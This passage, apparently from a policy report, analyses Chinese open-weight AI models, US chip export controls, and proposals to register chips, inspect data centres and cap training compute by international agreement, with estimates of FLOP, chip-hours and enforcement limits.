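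Assuming Moonshot trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times as much as DeepSeek's V3. Even with 15 trillion tokens, it would be almost three times as much. Moonshot narrowed the gap with American companies while using more compute than DeepSeek had, so its success is not an example of catching up without more compute.

At 40% of an H100's top speed, 1.9 × 10^25 operations take about 13 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 H200s, as several Chinese internet companies now have, could complete such a run in about 55 days. The new limit on renting would be a serious obstacle for a company that had to rely on one foreign data centre without a licence:

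| Training run | H100-class chip-hours | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| R1's additional training, starting from V3 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Pretraining of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | About 300,000 | 17 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | 5 months |
| A model the size of Kimi K3, on 30 trillion tokens | About 13 million | 2 years |

The rule therefore does little to stop a Chinese company from training a model like the ones contestants use, but if the authorities can enforce it, it makes training a frontier model abroad impractical.

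According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company very short of chips would probably charge more, though it might accept a loss to win customers.

Alibaba has moved towards keeping its best models closed. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, and it says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Comparisons of open-weight models leave out Qwen4-Max, so they no longer cover everything that Chinese companies can do.

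### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each open-weight model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day a public closed model had scored as well on an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
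| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

R1's 130 days reach back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model.

An open model's lag is smallest at release and then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. These results are consistent with Raschka's. If a new leading open model came out every 90 days and started 80 days behind, the lag would range from 80 to 170 days and average 125.

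The choice of tests matters more. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag in practical use. The analysis predates K3.1 Pro, and both lags may have shrunk since. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap between the countries could be larger or smaller.

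Amazon's position in the table suggests that chips are not the only cause of the lag. Amazon can buy any chip NVIDIA makes, yet its open model was further behind than Moonshot's. The American companies with the most compute mostly keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open and closed models partly reflects which companies choose to publish their models.

Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. According to Bloomberg, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading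 American ones within three to five years. He explained that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. These companies have an interest in asking for looser controls, but they also have an interest in looking strong to customers and investors, so their admissions of weakness deserve some weight.

### Whether scarcity defeats the controls

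One reading of the DeepSeek case is that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to find ways of using less compute, and that these methods brought them within a few months of the frontier. On this reading, the controls failed, or even backfired by creating more efficient competitors and a protected market for Chinese chip makers.

DeepSeek overlapped calculation and communication to suit a chip that existed only because of the controls, which supports part of this argument. But V3 is a poor test of what strict controls would do. DeepSeek trained it on chips that NVIDIA had designed to fall just outside the 2022 rule and that had the full arithmetic speed of an H100. Later models may also have benefited from smuggled or rented chips. If Chinese developers kept up by evading the controls, their progress is evidence of weak enforcement rather than of the benefits of scarcity.

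The claim about Chinese chip makers is more convincing. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the computing power. James reports that Chinese chips already dominate the home market. A country has good reason to build its own chips if it expects to lose access to foreign ones again, and looser American rules in 2026 did not remove that reason. The controls could therefore slow Chinese AI for some years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry. It is too early to say whether the delay will be worth it to the United States.

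The opposing reading is that efficiency methods spread, and an equal gain in efficiency doesn't close a gap in compute. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. Chinese companies also share more than they receive, because they publish a good deal about their models and the leading American companies publish little. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes the result as "perpetual catch-up", in which open models become cheap substitutes for what closed models could already do while the closed ones move on to more valuable tasks.

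More compute also helps outside the training budget, because a company can test more ideas before its final run and serve more people after it. Suppose a million people each use 100,000 tokens a day from a model with 104 billion active parameters, which is plausible if they use it as an agent. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If waiting for memory held H200s to a tenth of their top speed, about 2,400 of them could handle this. The large Chinese companies had each received 10,000 chips, enough to pretrain a Kimi K3 in two months, but serving it to ten million such users would take about 24,000.

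This supports the second reading more clearly for the scale of Chinese AI than for its quality. The best open Chinese model was only 64 days behind the public frontier when its weights were released. A lead of two to ten months is valuable to a company competing for customers, and perhaps to an army, but it gives governments very little time to prepare for a dangerous capability. The controls also don't stop people from downloading the weights once a Chinese company has released them.

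### Chinese models in the contests

DeepSeek and Alibaba made the base models for many of the leading low-budget entries, including the winners of the first two AIMO prizes, NVARC's ARC entry in 2025 and Frieder's in 2026. The main exception is the third AIMO round, in which many teams used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

These results support the scarcity argument in one respect. The controls did not stop Alibaba from making small models that are excellent for their size. In a country with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, only extremely strict controls could prevent a training run as small as Flash-Next's.

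The contests support the reply at least as strongly. NVARC and NemoSkills each won a contest with Chinese models, though both were teams of employees at NVIDIA, an American company with access to any chip it wanted. The Chinese company Moonshot, in turn, adopted the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. Nobody in these contests kept an efficiency advantage for long, because the winners had to publish their methods.

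An ARC entrant with four L4s is in a somewhat similar position to a developer under export controls, but entrants made much of their progress by using models that others had trained. Chinese developers can do this only in part, by learning from published methods and the output of American models. They trained their own base models, and the best of these, Kimi K3, is too large for contestants to run. At four bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, about fifteen times the memory of the four L4s.

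The contests also don't test serving a model to customers, which is the work a chip shortage hurts most. An entrant only has to answer a few hundred test inputs once. A Chinese company can therefore supply the base model for a winning entry and still lack the chips to offer its largest model to everyone who wants it.

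## Monitoring computing facilities and capping compute by agreement

Export controls limit who can buy or rent advanced chips, but they tell governments little about how the owners use them. Several groups have therefore proposed that governments register AI chips, inspect the data centres that hold them and agree to limit training. No such international agreement exists yet. The proposals only work if dangerous AI requires so many chips that inspectors can find them, and the contest results are one reason to doubt that it will keep requiring so many.

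### What inspectors could observe

A chip registry records where AI chips are and who owns them. New chips are easier to register than existing ones because so few factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international limits on AI. Seven include a registry, and seven include on-site inspectors. Five include reports on how owners use their compute, but only two would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

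Chips already in use are harder to register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but the large facilities it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. That threshold comes from a test in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of them. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

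Reports from cloud companies would show who rented chips and for how long. A frontier training run would stand out because it takes millions of chip-hours. Yoshihara's team further trained gpt-oss-120b for the Mathematical Olympiad using about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 210 H100-hours at 40% of top speed. A cloud company would have no obvious reason to notice a run that small.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to confirm that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart describe two methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, each chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it is. The second method is less intrusive but needs tamper-resistant chips. Governments could start inspections now, though *Hardware-Level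 Governance of AI Compute* cautions that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart propose checking training runs through a kind of compute accounting. A data centre declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors must account for at least 90% of the total to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10^22 FLOP, they must account for 99.9%. A lower cap therefore needs much more precise accounting, even if inspectors can enter the building at any time.

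Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users. If a group of 128 chips had fast links to each other but only slow links to other chips, it could serve a language model but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this is promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology. Most of their other technical methods need years of development, although physical access can often substitute for them.

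Two proposals from 2026 would monitor how companies divide their compute, without setting a FLOP limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job and publish the share of compute they spend on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They think strict audits could keep the error to about 6%, which is enough to distinguish those two figures. But in the hypothetical data centre, 6% of a month's compute is 432,000 chip-hours, more than the estimated 300,000 it took to pretrain Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

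Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that American companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. These percentages don't become obsolete as algorithms improve, but a company that doubles its total compute can also double the compute it uses for research. The rules would also miss developers too small to audit.

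### Numerical caps in the proposed agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. It is meant to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone can build it safely, which may take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff.

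The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of a model that predates the agreement could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. If one country suspected another of a violation, the United States and China could jointly order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours.

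Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with numerical limits: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their hardware limits into H100s:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware that triggers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
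| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, which reflects great uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit this uncertainty and choose a low limit to be cautious. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe, but Scher and colleagues argue that the limit has to be low enough to remain safe as algorithms improve.

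Every contest session fits under the lowest of these limits. An ARC Prize entry runs on four L4s, which together have about half the arithmetic speed of one H100, or around a thirtieth of the hardware a group could own without declaring it. The third Mathematical Olympiad round used one H100, and the NanoGPT speedrun uses eight. The standard speedrun script takes 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that would require approval. Some of the development behind the entries would exceed the lowest hardware limit, since METR gave each AI agent 32 H100s for its speedrun experiments.

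### Training, adapting and running a model

Monitoring is best suited to training frontier models, as are the threshold laws in Europe and the United States. Scher and colleagues put the training of gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but Yoshihara's team adapted it with less than a ten-thousandth of that. Running a model may take only a few small chips:

| Activity | Example | Registration and inspection | The draft's limits on training |
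|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Kimi K3, about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Banned |
| Training a smaller general model | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | Allowed with approval |
| Adapting an open-weight model | gpt-oss-120b for olympiad problems, about 3 × 10^20 FLOP | Only on clusters above 16 H100s | No approval needed up to 10^22 FLOP |
| Running an open-weight model | An ARC session with Flash-Next, about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP | Only on clusters above 16 H100s | None |

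The second row is a problem for the draft, because a model like the one behind Frieder's 87% on ARC-AGI-2 would fall below the ban's threshold. Inspectors could still refuse to approve it, or keep its newer methods off the approved list. The limits on adaptation are loose too. A team could train Flash-Next on about 280 billion more tokens, 28 times as many as Frieder's team is assumed to have used, before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

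Scher and colleagues chose not to cap the running of models so that people could keep using existing AI. When they wrote in 2025, they thought current models could not contribute much to AI research. They warn that once a model can do serious harm just by running, or can automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how it is used, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR's finding that AI had probably helped double the pace of improvement at Anthropic suggests that this point is much closer than it was when they wrote.

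### How much compute new methods take

Compute caps might also slow the research that makes them obsolete, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, examined this in July 2025 by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or inherited from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

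The compute used to develop the innovations varies widely. The experiments behind AdamW, a widely used optimizer, took about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, while those behind one method of predicting several tokens at once took 3.9 × 10^23. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. These were mostly faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that they worked. But many of the nine needed a lot of chips for a short time. One method of dividing training across machines needed the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

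Barnett then estimated that limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP, or eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival countries already have enough chips to keep innovating despite American export controls.

The figure for eight H100s relies on incomplete data. Barnett gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 or 14 of those 23 used no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Of the 13 with no hardware listed, ten used at least 10^22 FLOP, which would occupy eight H100s for more than a month. If those ten needed more hardware than that and the other three did not, 16 or 17 of the 36 would be within the eight-H100 limit, so "about half" is still roughly right.

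Applying both caps together would have been much more restrictive, because they rule out different innovations. Only about 11 of the 36 fit under both. The half that would have been allowed is also fairly old. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than GPT-2's compute, and seven used at least 60 times as much.

This fits the trend that Barnett found. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew by a factor of 2.5 each year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.1. Chip performance per dollar improves by only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap below that could slow progress considerably.

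But researchers may use more compute just because they have it. A team with thousands of chips has little reason to look for the smallest experiment that would prove its point unless its compute is capped. Barnett acknowledges this, and also that the papers leave out failed experiments, so they may understate the compute the research needed. Barnett calls the study initial work. It covers only two families of open models and leaves out methods for training models to reason, which produced much of the progress after 2024.

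### From a small experiment to a frontier model

An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that people in the industry often see this, and cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important gains depend on scale. The Chinchilla correction, for example, makes almost no difference in small runs, and DeepMind's experiments for it took about 10^23 FLOP. A group that secretly developed a method on eight chips would therefore need a much larger cluster to learn whether it helped at the frontier, and inspectors would be more likely to notice that cluster.

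Muon's history supports part of this argument, since it took companies with large clusters to show that the optimizer worked in very large models. But the companies did those runs openly, and only after Muon had been invented. Under a cap, people could keep producing such ideas in small experiments and leave the large-scale test to anyone who later obtained enough chips.

Proof that a method works at large scale also matters less to someone with modest aims. A group that wants to adapt an open-weight model for hacking only needs its method to work on that model. Compute caps are therefore likely to slow progress at the frontier more than they slow the spread of existing capabilities.

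### Caps that tighten over time

The limits can be lowered as algorithms improve, but they could reach the level of consumer PCs within a few years. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change them immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two within two years. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes one H100 as 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. The limit would therefore fall to the level of a consumer PC in about three and a half to five years, or in two to three years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year.

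Enforcement would fail before then, because Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and the draft's limit of 16 is already far below the size that satellites can find. At some point, a lower limit mainly affects people who would have obeyed the old one. Such a limit would also extend monitoring to private homes, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable even if possible.

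Governments may also want a way to loosen the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews arms-control and environmental treaties and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the cap. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Without an exit, a government that changed its mind about AI might break the agreement, but this exit would give the other members only a few months to respond.

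### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues propose slowing the decline in required compute by restricting the research that causes it. The restrictions in their draft agreement cover research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The draft allows work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Where it bans a line of research outright, it also bans publishing, teaching or funding that research.

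Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such rules. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors at AI companies, and software that checks a company's code for prohibited work. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for methods that did not exist when the ban began. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, which makes enforcement more manageable. But as AI does more of the research, a secret project would need fewer experts and could rely mainly on its chips.

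Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its current level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to at most about 1.12-fold, and the limit of 16 H100s would take at least 35 years to fall to the level of a home computer. This delay explains why Scher and colleagues consider the ban essential despite disliking it. But progress might not slow in proportion, especially if AI systems replaced the people who left.

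The ban would severely harm research. It would probably cover the NanoGPT speedrun, and ARC Prize winners could not legally publish their code if it contained a prohibited method. Predicting which work will advance general AI is also hard, so cautious officials could block much harmless research. Scher warns that governments could misuse the same powers for surveillance and political repression.

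There is some precedent in American law, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. Courts still haven't settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. But nuclear weapons require rare materials, so publishing a design doesn't let every reader build one, whereas anyone with a few chips can try out a published training method.

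### Control of model weights

Restricting access to weights would affect contestants and other low-budget users more directly. Scher proposes better security at AI companies and rules or norms on releasing weights, mainly to stop the spread of models that can do AI research. Another option is chips that run only approved models. Scher notes that digital rights management, the closest existing technology, has a poor record.

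Keeping weights private comes too late for models that people have already downloaded, so the draft agreement limits further training of those models instead of trying to recall them. For future models, it would require every capable developer to cooperate. If American companies kept their weights private but Alibaba or Moonshot did not, the effect on contestants would be small. Company security is also unlikely to stop a determined state from stealing weights, though it could stop most criminals.

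A ban on open weights would sacrifice their benefits. Nguyen and Trinh could prune Flash-Next and measure the effects only because Alibaba had published it. Without open weights, small companies and universities would depend on a few large suppliers, who could change their prices or terms at will. The case for withholding a model is stronger when tests show that it has a specific dangerous ability than the case for withholding every model above some amount of compute. Tests can miss abilities, but developers can run them before release, while they can still withhold the model.

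### Preparing society for wide access

If small groups will eventually have dangerous capabilities whatever governments do, the remaining option is to make those capabilities less harmful. Software companies can fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such defences work regardless of how much compute the attacker has, need no international agreement, and put few restrictions on research. Finke lists such preparation as one possible condition for relaxing a cap, but notes that progress is hard to measure.

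Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a time, for instance while the operators of power grids and hospitals are still fixing old software. A superintelligent AI could also invent attacks that nobody has prepared for.

These are good reasons not to rely on resilience alone, especially against superintelligence and pandemics, where one failure could be irreversible. They are weaker for much of computer crime, because defenders can use the same models as attackers and often get them first. That head start helps less if it is short, and the best open Chinese model came out only about two months behind the public frontier. Many organisations take longer than that to update their software. Delaying the release of the most dangerous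 models could therefore help defenders more than a lower limit on chips, provided they used the time to fix their systems.
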